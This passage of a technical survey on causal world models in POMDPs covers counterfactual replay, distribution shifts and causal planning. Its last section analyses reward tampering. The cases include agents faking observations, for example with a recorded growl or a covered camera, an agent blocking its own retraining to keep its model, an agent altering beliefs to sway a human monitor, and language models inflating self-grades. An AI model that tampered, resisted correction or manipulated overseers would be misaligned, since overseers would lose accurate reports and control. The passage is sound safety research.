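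With no data from the episode, many generated levels were malformed or unsolvable, and the estimates were far off. The error fell as the networks received more of the episode, and the estimates were accurate with all 50 steps. Reweighting the recorded returns without a model gave relative errors above 0.8 because the random policy behaved too differently from the others.

*Counterfactually guided policy search* uses the same approach to train a policy. The algorithm infers a level from each recorded episode, simulates ten new attempts at it and shifts the policy towards the more successful ones. A mixture of the current policy and an expert policy generates the attempts, and the expert's share shrinks over time. The resulting policy outperformed one trained on levels generated without using any observations and one trained on levels inferred from the first observation alone. The second comparison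 isolates the value of hindsight, because the agent has only the first observation when it makes its first move.

The test favoured the method. Besides having the true rules, the networks saw the real levels during training, which a learner outside a simulator usually can't do. Buesing and colleagues consider accurate inference the most restrictive requirement. If the model attributes a bad outcome to the agent's actions when the environment caused it, it will overestimate how well other actions would have worked.

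*ACAMDA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also learns the causal structure, from small datasets of non-expert behaviour. Given a recorded move from one state to the next, the system generates the state that a different action would have produced and adds it to the training data. According to the project's page, *Counterfactual-based Data Augmentation for Control*, tests covered synthetic data, control tasks and inventory management. The method did about as well as leading model-based methods when the test environment matched the training environment, and clearly better in unfamiliar environments. *Counterfactual experience augmented off-policy reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that ACAMDA has no published code and is difficult to reproduce, so these results are weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments.

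Replays can also separate the effect of an action from luck. Many algorithms reinforce an action according to how far its return exceeds a baseline, such as the average return of other simulated attempts from the same state. If each attempt has its own luck, a good action can look bad because it was unlucky. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) simulates all the attempts with the same luck as the real episode.

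In one test, the agent sees a number c and chooses an action a, and random noise u is added to the action. The reward is highest when a + u equals c. An ordinary model has to learn how the noise is distributed. A counterfactual model can subtract a from the observed sum to recover u, then add u to the alternative action. As the noise increased, the counterfactual model became easier to learn than the ordinary one, and agents trained with it learned faster.

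They then used Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. They trained an image-generating model on recorded play, ran it backwards to find the random input that would reproduce an observed frame, and ran it forwards again with a different action. The obstacles mostly stayed where they were. Over 15 training runs, the average share of obstacles that the trained agents hit was:

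| Source of the simulated attempts | Fresh luck | Same luck as the real episode |
|---|---|---|
| The game itself | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| A learned model | 7.9% | 3.8% |

Results varied between runs by about 14 percentage points with fresh luck and by about 1 point or less with shared luck. A few failed runs may therefore explain much of the gap between the averages, though avoiding such failures is still useful.

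Kim and colleagues work with decision processes whose state the agent observes, so their results don't test inference about a hidden state. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) does use POMDPs, including a maze with identical-looking corridors, where its method raised the success rate from 67.3% to 78.9%. But its "counterfactuals" are predictions of what different actions would do from the agent's present belief, so they answer interventional questions, which don't require hindsight.

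When the true SCM is unknown, training can use any SCM that matches the environment's tables. Kim and colleagues prove that such an SCM gives the right policy update on average, provided that its counterfactuals are computed exactly. The choice of SCM affects only how much the updates vary.

Explaining a single episode is more demanding. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists causal credit assignment and safety evaluation among the uses of counterfactuals, and warns that a replay does not isolate the effect of the decision if it silently changes the background conditions. Suppose the agent opens the left-hand door, finds the tiger on the left in the next round and loses 100 by opening that door again. Under the zookeeper's first rule, the earlier choice did not contribute to the loss. Under the second, opening the right-hand door earlier would have prevented it.

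## Planning when the environment's mechanisms change

Suppose thicker doors reduce the accuracy of the agent's hearing from 85% to 65%. In the tiger network, this changes only the table for the sound, not those for the rewards and the tiger's movements. An agent that stores the tables separately can replace one number and plan again, which gives the rule of waiting until one side leads by five growls. An agent that has learned only the old rule, to open a door once one side leads by two, has no table to update. With a lead of two, the probability that the tiger is on that side is now only 0.78, so opening the other door loses 14.7 on average.

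Thicker doors don't change how the agent calculates its belief, but the calculation uses the 85% figure, so the agent has to correct that figure too.

This advantage depends on the arrows pointing from cause to effect. One can describe the tiger and a single growl equally well with the arrow reversed, using the probability of each sound and the probability of each location given the sound. Now suppose the tiger starts to prefer the left, and is there 80% of the time:

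| Network | Table entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger → sound | P(tiger left) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| | P(sound left, given tiger left) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | P(sound left, given tiger right) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| sound → tiger | P(sound left) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| | P(tiger left, given sound left) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| | P(tiger left, given sound right) | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The causal network needs one new number, compared with three for the reversed one. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that the causal model relearns faster than the reversed one by a large factor when the change affects the cause. If the agent's hearing changes instead, both networks here need two new numbers.

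### Shifts as matrices

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, build a planning framework on this separation. In their *causal POMDP*, several variables V₁, …, Vₙ make up the state, and each has its own transition table:

T(s, a, s′) = T₁(v₁′ | a, pa₁) × … × Tₙ(vₙ′ | a, paₙ)

A variable's parents can be variables from the previous step or variables that come before it in the same step. The agent observes a subset of the state variables, so in the tiger problem the growl is part of the state, and a change in the agent's hearing is a change in one of the Tᵢ. The diagram has decision and reward nodes but no belief node, so the belief is again calculated outside the graph.

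A *distribution shift* is a change in the probabilities of a variable. Ceriscioli and Mohan represent it by a matrix whose entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that the shift turns the value xᵢ into xⱼ. Each row adds up to 1, and the new table is

P(X = xⱼ | pa; σ) = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ P(X = xᵢ | pa)

where σ is the name of the shift. For the thicker doors, take a matrix that leaves a growl on its original side with probability 5/7 and moves it to the other side with probability 2/7. When the tiger is on the left, the growl now comes from the left with probability

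5/7 × 0.85 + 2/7 × 0.15 = 0.65

A single matrix like this can only degrade the agent's hearing. It can't raise accuracy from 65% to 85%, because scrambling a growl after the fact can't add information about the tiger's location. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that a shift can turn any distribution into any other, but the matrix in their proof depends on the values of the parents. Improving the agent's hearing takes a separate matrix for each tiger location, which amounts to writing a new table.

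Data may not reveal which shift occurred. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, somebody alters a fair coin so that it lands heads three quarters of the time. Two different shifts fit:

| | Heads becomes | Tails becomes | New chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 1 | heads | heads or tails, equally likely | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Shift 2 | heads or tails, equally likely | heads | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |

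Both shifts give this coin the same table, so no number of tosses can tell them apart, and an agent that bets only on this coin doesn't need to. The difference matters if the same alteration is then made to another coin. A coin that used to land heads 80% of the time would do so 90% of the time under shift 1 and 60% under shift 2.

### Planning with a known or unknown shift

If the agent knows the shift, it replaces the affected table and has an ordinary POMDP. It can also work out in advance how an old plan would fare. The best three-step tiger plan, worth 2.72 with 85% hearing, opens a door only if the first two growls match. With 65% hearing they match 54.5% of the time, and the plan is worth

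−2 + 0.545 × (−14.72) + 0.455 × (−1) ≈ −10.5

so the agent should listen three times instead, for −3.

If the agent doesn't know the shift, Ceriscioli and Mohan give it a *joint belief* b(s, σ), a probability for each combination of state and shift. The update is the usual one, carried out with each shift's own tables:

b′(s′, σ) = α O(s′, o′) Σ_s b(s, σ) P(s′ | s, a, σ)

α again makes the probabilities add up to 1, and O(s′, o′) is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 otherwise. The shift stays the same from step to step.

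Say the agent thinks 85% and 65% hearing equally likely, and has no idea where the tiger is. It then listens:

| Growls heard | P(tiger left) | P(hearing is 85% accurate) | Expected reward for opening right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.75 | 0.50 | −17.5 |
| left, left | 0.89 | 0.58 | −2.4 |
| left, right | 0.50 | 0.36 | −45 |
| left, left, left | 0.95 | 0.66 | +4.6 |

The agent can't learn how accurate its hearing is from one growl, but it can learn something from a second, because growls heard accurately tend to come from the same side. After hearing two growls on the left, an agent that was sure its hearing was 85% accurate would open the right-hand door, but this agent, which is unsure of its accuracy, should listen again.

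The agent needs a joint belief about where the tiger is and how good its own hearing is. After the first growl, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 if the hearing is good and 0.65 if it is poor, so the two beliefs are already dependent. An agent that multiplied separate beliefs together would put the probability at 0.90 after the second growl, instead of the correct 0.89. The error is small, but opening the door becomes as good as listening at exactly 0.90.

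An unknown shift also gives the agent a reason to learn from its rewards. Unlike the tiger's location, the agent's hearing doesn't reset between rounds, so finding the tiger behind the door it judged safe is lasting evidence that its hearing is poor. Ceriscioli and Mohan's update uses only observations, so a modeller would have to treat the reward as an observation.

### The convexity theorem

Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem is that, with finitely many decisions left, the best achievable value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the joint belief. Methods based on alpha-vectors rely on this shape. The proof works backwards from the last decision:

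1. With one decision left, action a earns Σ_s ∫ R(s, a) b(s, σ) dσ on average. This is linear in b, and the best value is the largest of these expressions.
2. Suppose that with n − 1 decisions left, the value is the largest of N linear functions, each with coefficients α(s′, σ).
3. Put the updated belief into one of these functions. The update divides by the probability of the observation, and the Bellman equation multiplies by it, so the two cancel. The result is linear in the old belief, with coefficients Σ_s′ O(s′, o′) P(s′ | s, a, σ) α(s′, σ).
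4. A plan picks an action and then one of the N functions for each possible observation. Adding up the discounted results and the immediate reward gives another linear function. With |A| actions and |Ω| observations there are at most |A| × N^|Ω| of these, and the best value is the largest.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's own last step picks the functions separately for each belief, so it doesn't show whether finitely many are enough. Counting all the combinations, as in step 4, shows that they are.

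With two decisions left, the tiger problem still has 27 plans, but each now has four coefficients instead of two. One plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door after a growl on the left and otherwise listen again. With good hearing, this plan earns 7.35 if the tiger is on the left and −16.85 if it is on the right. With poor hearing, it earns 5.15 or −36.65. If the agent has already heard one growl on the left, the plan's expected value is −2.88, so listening twice is better.

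Very little of this is new if there are finitely many possible shifts. The unknown shift is one more hidden variable, and it never changes. Each pair (s, σ) of a state and a shift is therefore a state of a larger POMDP, to which Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 theorem already applies.

The integral is needed when the shifts form a continuum, such as when the agent's hearing could have any accuracy between 50% and 100%. Porta, Vlassis and colleagues (2006), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Continuous POMDPs*, had already proved the same property for continuous states with discrete actions and observations, and one can treat an unknown accuracy as a continuous part of the state. They credit Duff with showing it in 2002 for unknown transition probabilities when the agent can see the state. Poupart and Vlassis, in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains*, handled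 unknown probabilities in POMDPs with several state variables and found a family of beliefs that keeps its form under updating. Ceriscioli and Mohan acknowledge that their proof takes an approach similar to Porta's. They mainly add the causal description of the unknown quantity as a change to particular tables.

The theorem also helps tractability less than Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest. In the continuous case, each plan's coefficients form a function of σ instead of a short list of numbers, and Porta, Spaan and Vlassis note that such functions typically grow more complex with every step of planning. Planning can also be hard with finitely many shifts. If each of the coffee robot's five variables could follow any of three tables, there would be 3⁵ = 243 shifts, and its 32 states would become 32 × 243 = 7,776.

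The result depends on the agent having a prior probability for each shift, which lets it average over the shifts. Ceriscioli and Mohan cite earlier work in which more general kinds of ambiguity about the environment destroy convexity.

The paper has no experiments, so it does not show how well an agent could identify a shift in practice. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) offers some indirect evidence by comparing learned models with and without a causal graph that restricts which variables can influence which. On matched data with everything visible, the graph did not change errors in unfamiliar conditions. However, it limited the spread of errors under partial observability and helped when the environment's layout changed. Learning a robust causal model from correlated, low-level sensor readings with few interventions proved practically intractable.

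### A robot near a magnet

Sometimes the action node's conditional probability table changes. For example, a robot's old records may date from when it acted on reflex. Once a planner chooses its actions instead, P(s′ | s, do(a)) stays valid, but P(s′ | s, a) estimated from those records may not.

*CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023) builds this distinction into AR-DESPOT, an existing POMDP planner that searches a tree of sampled futures. The simulated robot starts in the corner of a small grid, three squares below its goal. In the last square before the goal, a magnet has a 10% chance of turning the robot's sense of direction 90° to the left and a 10% chance of turning it 90° to the right. The robot can't perceive this error, but its reflexes respond to it, so it chooses "up" 85% of the time when there is an error and 5% of the time when there is none.

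Only 0.04/0.21, or about 19%, of the recorded "up" moves in that square therefore worked without an error. If the planner sets the action, going up works about 72% of the time. A planner that uses the 19% figure will avoid the square and take a longer route.

Reaching the goal earned 100, a collision cost 50 and each move cost 1. Each planner had 100 runs with a model learned from data and 100 with the true model. The table gives average discounted rewards with their standard errors:

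| Planner's transition table | Learned model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, P(s′ given s, a) | 0.7 ± 7.7 | 10.8 ± 8.5 |
| Interventional, P(s′ given s, do(a)) | 21.9 ± 9.2 | 15.5 ± 9.3 |

With the learned model, the causal planner took the short route in all 100 runs and reached the goal in 53. The other planner strongly preferred the long route and reached the goal in 42. The routes are clear evidence that the correction changes the plan as intended. The evidence on rewards is weak, since the gap is about 1.8 standard errors with the learned model and 0.4 with the true one.

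Textbook POMDPs already treat actions as interventions, so the original planner would have made the same correction if it had been given the right table, even though Cannizzaro and Kunze present confounding as a weakness of standard POMDP planners. Getting the table is harder. The 800,000 samples used for learning included the magnet's effect, on the assumption that a survey team could measure it beforehand.

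The planner also needed 150 seconds per move in a world of 12 states, which is far too slow for a working robot. Cannizzaro and Kunze point out that the robot might do even better by noticing its own reflex, as the gambler notices an inclination, because a reflex to go up in that square means an 81% chance of an error.

No later work appears to have tested the planner itself. *Towards Probabilistic Causal Discovery, Inference & Explanations for Autonomous Drones* (2023) cites it but concerns mine surveying, and *COBRA-PPM* (2024) applies causal models to robots that handle objects.

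### Must an adaptable agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent cannot adapt as well without a causal model as with one if it has to cope with a large enough set of shifts. For almost all decision tasks in the class they study, anyone who knows the agent's best policy under every shift can reconstruct the graph and tables for all the variables that influence its reward. If the policies are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small.

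The method finds the point at which an agent switches decisions. In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan give an example in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing a hidden variable that is 0 or 1. The agent is told that the variable will be left alone with probability q and otherwise set to 1. Guessing 0 is best as long as q × P(0) is above one half, so if the agent switches at q = 5/7, P(0) must be 0.7. Repeating this while setting other variables shows which of them affect this probability, and therefore where the arrows in the causal graph are.

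Richens and Everitt assume only that the agent observes the parents of its decision, and the causal model they reconstruct from its policies includes hidden variables. But the agent must be told which shift has occurred, and it must respond well to shifts in the hidden variables too. The proof also requires that the agent's action not affect the environment, which rules out most POMDPs. The agent's policies together contain enough information to determine the causal model, but the agent need not store anything that looks like a graph.

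Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the restriction on actions and apply the result to POMDPs. In the workshop version, the observer must already know the reward function, the list of variables, and anything the action affects within the same time step. The agent sees the same subset of the state variables at every step, and these are the only parents of its action. An agent that acts on a belief doesn't fit this description unless the belief is one of the visible variables.

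*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents with memory and reaches a more limited conclusion about the environment. Under partial observability, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance doesn't by itself reveal the transition table. It does put requirements on the agent's memory. Suppose the forgetful agent, which remembers only the last growl, has to bet on the side of the next one. The next growl comes from the left with probability 0.83 after "left, left", and with probability 0.17 after "right, right, right, left". Both histories end in "left", so the agent has to bet the same way after each. If they are equally common, it loses on average about 40% of its achievable success rate, however it bets.

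The same argument applies to an unknown shift. If the same last observation justifies opposite confident bets in two versions of the environment, an agent that does well in both must remember which version it is in. It doesn't need to track a shift that never changes the best bet. For example, if the agent only has to name the likelier door, it can ignore a drop in its hearing accuracy from 85% to 80%.

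## Rewards computed from the belief node

In the tiger problem, the reward depends on where the tiger really is. In practice, an agent's reward usually comes from a program that computes it from sensor data, and the agent may be able to interfere with the sensors. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem with influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their terms, an agent tampers with the input to its reward function if it changes how the observations relate to the features that matter for the task, beyond the variation the designer intended. For example, a robot can turn its head to change what its camera shows without tampering, but taping a picture over the lens is tampering. Rewriting the reward program is a separate problem with its own remedies.

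Suppose the tiger can be in either of two rooms, and the agent's task is to get it into the left-hand one. At each step, a microphone identifies the tiger's room correctly 85% of the time, and the reward program pays 1 if the growl seems to come from the left. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 and has two options:

- It can drive the tiger to the left, which works 60% of the time if the tiger is on the right and does nothing if it is already on the left.
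- It can play a recording of a growl in the left-hand room, loud enough to drown out the tiger.

Driving raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.8, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71. The recording has no effect on the tiger and gives a reward of 1.

### From a false observation to a reward

Everitt and colleagues give the observation mechanism its own node, Θᴼ. In the example, its value is whether the microphone picks up the tiger or the recording. The agent's first action can then affect the next reward in two ways:

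- A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂, where the agent moves the tiger and the sound changes as a result;
- A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where the agent changes only what the microphone picks up.

The second path is the basis for Claim 6, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an *instrumental goal* to tamper with its reward inputs. Having such a goal means that the agent can tamper with the inputs and that doing so would increase its reward.

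Everitt and colleagues illustrate the claim with a gridworld where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, until the agent tries to add a fifth, which removes them all. The board has only one real diamond, but an agent that collects four fake diamonds and then looks at the goal area receives the reward for four.

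Tampering has a downside if the agent needs the same observations to act. With four fake diamonds in view, for example, the agent can no longer see the real one. In the diagram, this downside arises through the path O₂ → A₂ → R₃. If the reward program has its own camera, the agent can corrupt that camera and still see clearly, which makes tampering more attractive.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives conditions under which tampering is always best. The conditions are that rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action earns 1 in every state, and honest actions earn at most r on average, where r is below 1. Tampering at every step then earns 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total. An honest action followed by the best possible future earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. In the microphone example r is 0.85, so an agent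 that drives the tiger instead of playing the recording loses at least 0.15. Losing information doesn't matter under these conditions, because an agent that always tampers doesn't need it.

### Hibbard's proposal

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) suggested computing the reward from the agent's learned model of the world and using observations only to keep that model accurate. Hibbard compares this to an owner who cares about dogs that are out of sight and uses a mental model to judge how they are. When watching a film, the owner sees things that aren't there, but knows this and doesn't change their beliefs about the real world.

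In the network, this means replacing the arrow from the observation to the reward with an arrow from the belief. Suppose the reward equals the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. An agent that knows it is playing a recording also knows that it would hear the same sound wherever the tiger was, so its belief stays at 0.5. The expected rewards are:

| Action | Reward for a growl from the left | Reward equal to the exact belief | Reward equal to a belief that mistakes the recording for a growl |
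|---|---|---|---|
| Drive the tiger to the left | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Play the recording | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

With an exact belief, faking doesn't pay because of a general property of Bayes' rule:

Σ_o′ P(o′ | h, a) P(z′ | h, a, o′) = P(z′ | h, a)

The agent's next belief, averaged over everything it might observe, equals its prediction before observing anything. Moving the tiger can raise this average, but corrupting the observations cannot.

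The same holds for any reward of the form Σ_z b(z) r(z, a), which is linear in the belief. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) notes that this is the traditional POMDP reward. Under Hibbard's proposal, an agent with a linear reward and an exact belief therefore calculates the standard POMDP objective itself instead of taking its reward from a sensor.

Hibbard himself argues that faking observations destroys useful information. In one example, an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting the next position of a switch it can observe. The switch takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays put. An agent that watches the switch is right 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one that permanently overrides its observations. Hibbard acknowledges that this argument doesn't apply in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model no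 longer needs to observe anything. Faking its observations would then not hurt the agent, but it wouldn't help either if the reward is linear.

### When faking still pays

The last column of the table describes an agent that correctly predicts what the recording will sound like, but then updates its belief as if the tiger had growled. It expects its belief to rise to 0.85, so it prefers the recording. This agent's prediction and update contradict each other, which can't happen if both come from one probability model but could if designers train separate networks for the two. A consistent model can also be wrong. If the agent has mistakenly learned that the playback button brings the tiger to the left-hand room, it will press the button and believe it has achieved its goal.

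In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction for a person working with an AI assistant. If the person knows the assistant's policy, their beliefs can become less certain but stay calibrated when the assistant makes their observations less informative. If the person assumes that nobody has interfered with the observations, their beliefs can become systematically wrong.

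Even with an exact belief, the agent can sometimes get more reward by faking or hiding observations if the reward isn't linear in the belief. Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 whenever the belief in "left" is at least 0.9, so that the agent is rewarded only when success is fairly certain. At a belief of 0.85, the agent has a reason to listen again. At 0.97, however, the next growl has a 17% chance of being heard from the right, which would lower the belief to 0.85 and stop the reward. If the tiger stays where it is, the agent then gets more reward by covering the microphone.

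Researchers use nonlinear rewards on beliefs, mainly to make agents gather information. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) traces the standard model, the ρ-POMDP, to work by Araya-López and colleagues in 2010. A common choice of reward is negative entropy, which is highest when the agent is certain of the state. It is a convex function of the belief, so extra information never lowers its expected value, and the agent has no reason to cover the microphone. But this reward is just as high when the agent is certain but wrong about which room the tiger is in. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, adapted the planner POMCP to work with any reward function on beliefs.

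The belief must also represent the right thing. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on a part of the state that the delusion does not affect. If its utility is the reward signal it receives, delusion is optimal. A designer therefore gains nothing by telling the agent to maximise its belief that "the microphone reports left". Hibbard objected that the utility functions in this theorem differ in spirit from the original proposal. In his own paper, he shows that the approach works in two examples, but not that it works in general, and warns that the designer's description of the goal may match nothing in the model the agent learns.

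A model trained only to predict observations may not learn to represent the goal. In the gridworld, the agent's view starts out clear and the agent can remove the fakes, so it might see the real diamond again. A good predictive model therefore has to keep track of the real diamond. If the agent could never see past the fakes, the model could predict every observation without representing the real diamond.

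The reward program also has to interpret the belief correctly. This is easy if the belief is a list of labelled probabilities, but harder if it is the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might earn rewards by reaching belief states that the program misinterprets.

### Rewards based on the whole history

A reward program could instead use the complete record of observations and actions. According to Claim 7, some history-based reward function avoids the tampering problem whenever a deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task. The proof uses a function that rewards the agent only as long as every action matches that policy. In the gridworld, the agent would be rewarded for moving up, moving right and then stopping. But anyone who knew the policy could program it directly, so the claim shows only that such a function exists.

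The exact belief is a function of the history, so a history-based program could calculate it and copy any belief-based reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where Hibbard returned to the proposal, likewise notes that a utility computed from a learned model depends on the entire history, because the model does. A belief-based reward can't always copy a history-based one. For example, a history-based program can penalize the agent for playing the recording, but a belief about the tiger's location doesn't show whether the agent played it. The belief has the advantage of being shorter than the history and already containing what the agent uses to plan.

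*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Its tasks depend on history, so the agent may have to visit a coffee machine before an office, for example. A small state machine tracks which steps the agent has completed. The sensors that detect these steps are unreliable, so the system keeps a belief over the state machine's states and uses it to give extra rewards for progress. It performed about as well as systems with hand-written state machines, and better than recurrent neural networks. Rewards computed from beliefs can therefore help in training, but the experiments tested only sensor errors that were not biased toward higher reward. They did not test tampering, in which an agent chooses errors that increase its reward.

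### Changes to the predictive model

The agent computes its belief with a predictive model, which may change with further training. Suppose the belief is a pair of numbers, (left, right), and the reward is the first number. After retraining, the model might store the same numbers in the opposite order. The program would then reward the agent for getting the tiger into the right-hand room, although nothing in the environment had changed.

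Everitt and colleagues represent the predictive model at each step with a node, Θᴾᴹ. They write B₃¹ for the belief at step 3 according to the model from step 1, and R₃¹ for the reward that the agent at step 1 assigns to that belief. The agent at step 1 chooses action A₁¹, and its successor at step 2 chooses A₂², each using its current model.

Say that retraining will swap the two numbers before step 2 unless the agent blocks it, at a cost of 0.1. With the old model, the agent at step 2 would drive the tiger to the left, and its belief in "left" would be 0.8 on average. With the new model it would drive the tiger to the right. Assuming this works equally well, the average belief in "left", judged by the old model, would be only 0.2. An agent that takes this into account at step 1 expects to gain 0.6 by blocking the retraining, and does so. Its reason corresponds to the path

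A₁¹ → Θᴾᴹ₂ → A₂² → B₃¹ → R₃¹

More generally, an agent that expects its future self to use a changed model may have an instrumental goal to preserve the present one (Claim 8). The claim assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the environment only through the agent's actions. If the agent could also change the reward function, it could accept the retraining and make the program read the second number instead.

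The alternative is an agent that plans as if it will always use its present model. In the example, it expects 0.8 whether or not the retraining takes place, so it won't give up reward to prevent the retraining. No directed path in its diagram leads from its action through Θᴾᴹ₂ to one of its rewards. According to Claim 9, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model, under the same two assumptions. The designer also has to make it plan as if its future self won't use the new model as information about the state. Otherwise, an arrow from Θᴾᴹ₂ to its planned next action would create such a path.

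This agent's plan is based on a false forecast, since after retraining it will drive the tiger to the right. Claim 9 rules out one reason for interfering with the model but doesn't guarantee good results. An agent that doesn't resist retraining also has no reason to protect its model from accidental damage.

The privacy assumption can fail when people monitor the agent. Suppose a keeper watches a screen that shows the agent's belief and closes the gate between the rooms when it reaches 0.97. The belief now affects the environment directly, which creates the path

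A₁¹ → Θᴾᴹ₂ → B₂² → S₃ → B₃¹ → R₃¹

Even an agent that plans as if its model will never change may then have a reason to alter the model to influence the keeper.

### What the paths prove

Claim 9 concerns only the predictive model. The combined diagram still contains the path A₁¹ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → B₂¹ → R₂¹, so the agent can still influence its reward by changing what it observes. The same diagram describes both the exact agent, which gains nothing from the recording, and the agent that mistakes the recording for a growl. The two agents differ in the table for the belief node.

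Everitt and colleagues make the general point that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish that one is present. An agent can gain by influencing a variable only if a directed path runs from one of its actions through that variable to a reward. If there is such a path, the gain depends on the conditional probability tables. Ruling out a goal also requires the diagram to be correct, since a missing arrow is an assumption about the world.

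They also use the rule that if every path from an observation to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. The rule doesn't apply to a belief-based reward, because the path O₂ → B₂¹ → R₂¹ contains no action. But if the reward is linear in the belief and the belief is exact, redrawing the reward as a function of the true state doesn't change any policy's expected return. In the new diagram, observations can affect rewards only through later actions, so the rule applies and the arrows alone rule out any gain from faking.

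An incentive also differs from a learned behaviour. A path may represent a way of gaining reward that the agent never discovers, and training may produce behaviour that the reward doesn't favour.

### Experiments on tampering

No published experiment appears to have tested a belief-based reward on an agent that can corrupt its own observations. A related paper, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), cites the belief-based objective and examines two kinds of input tampering, a falsified report and a hidden observation, but its measure depends on the true state of the person receiving care.

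A reward that depends on a system's stated beliefs can inflate those beliefs, as language-model experiments by Africa and Ting show. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside score alone determined the reward, Llama's summary grades were still about 0.55 too high, compared with 0.92 when those grades set the reward. Removing the link between grade and reward therefore reduced the inflation but did not eliminate overconfidence.

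The model chooses its self-grade, so the self-grade is an action with an arrow directly to the reward, even though it resembles a belief about the quality of an answer. Hibbard's proposal requires a belief that comes from an update rule the agent can't choose to override. The experiment therefore doesn't test that proposal, though it does show a risk of rewarding reported beliefs.

Another approach shortens the agent's planning horizon. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They use an influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it may still have an incentive to manipulate the overseer's judgement. In one of their gridworlds, the agent is supposed to deliver one block but can score twice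 by first covering a camera. Using the released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led to this cheating in 91.5% of cases, and MONA in none.

Those results used an ideal overseer. When Heath replaced it with a learned one, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. The agent was trained very briefly, so it may not have cheated because it had learned so little. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may have tendencies that this training didn't give it.

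*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports experiments with the opposite mismatch between incentive and behaviour. An agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it earned rewards for relieving three artificial needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents also had a button that reset all the needs to zero. Pressing it is a form of input tampering, because the reward program takes those needs as input.

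The best plan was to press the button once or twice and finish the task. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, the best routes that did both earned at least 1.46 per episode, while relieving needs could earn at most 0.75. But PPO, a standard training algorithm, learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

Most of these agents stayed close to random behaviour and had not learned to tamper skilfully. In two of the four settings, they pressed the button less often than a random agent would. Metoyer more cautiously describes this as the algorithm failing to learn the task. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs of one setting, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only three. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) found a similar drop, from 20 successful runs out of 20 to 4, with reward functions produced by an automated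 search.

Good behaviour in training may not last either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent with no opportunity to tamper during training might later work out that its rewards came from a mechanism it could control. If so, an experiment in which tampering is impossible can't show how the agent would behave once it was able to tamper.
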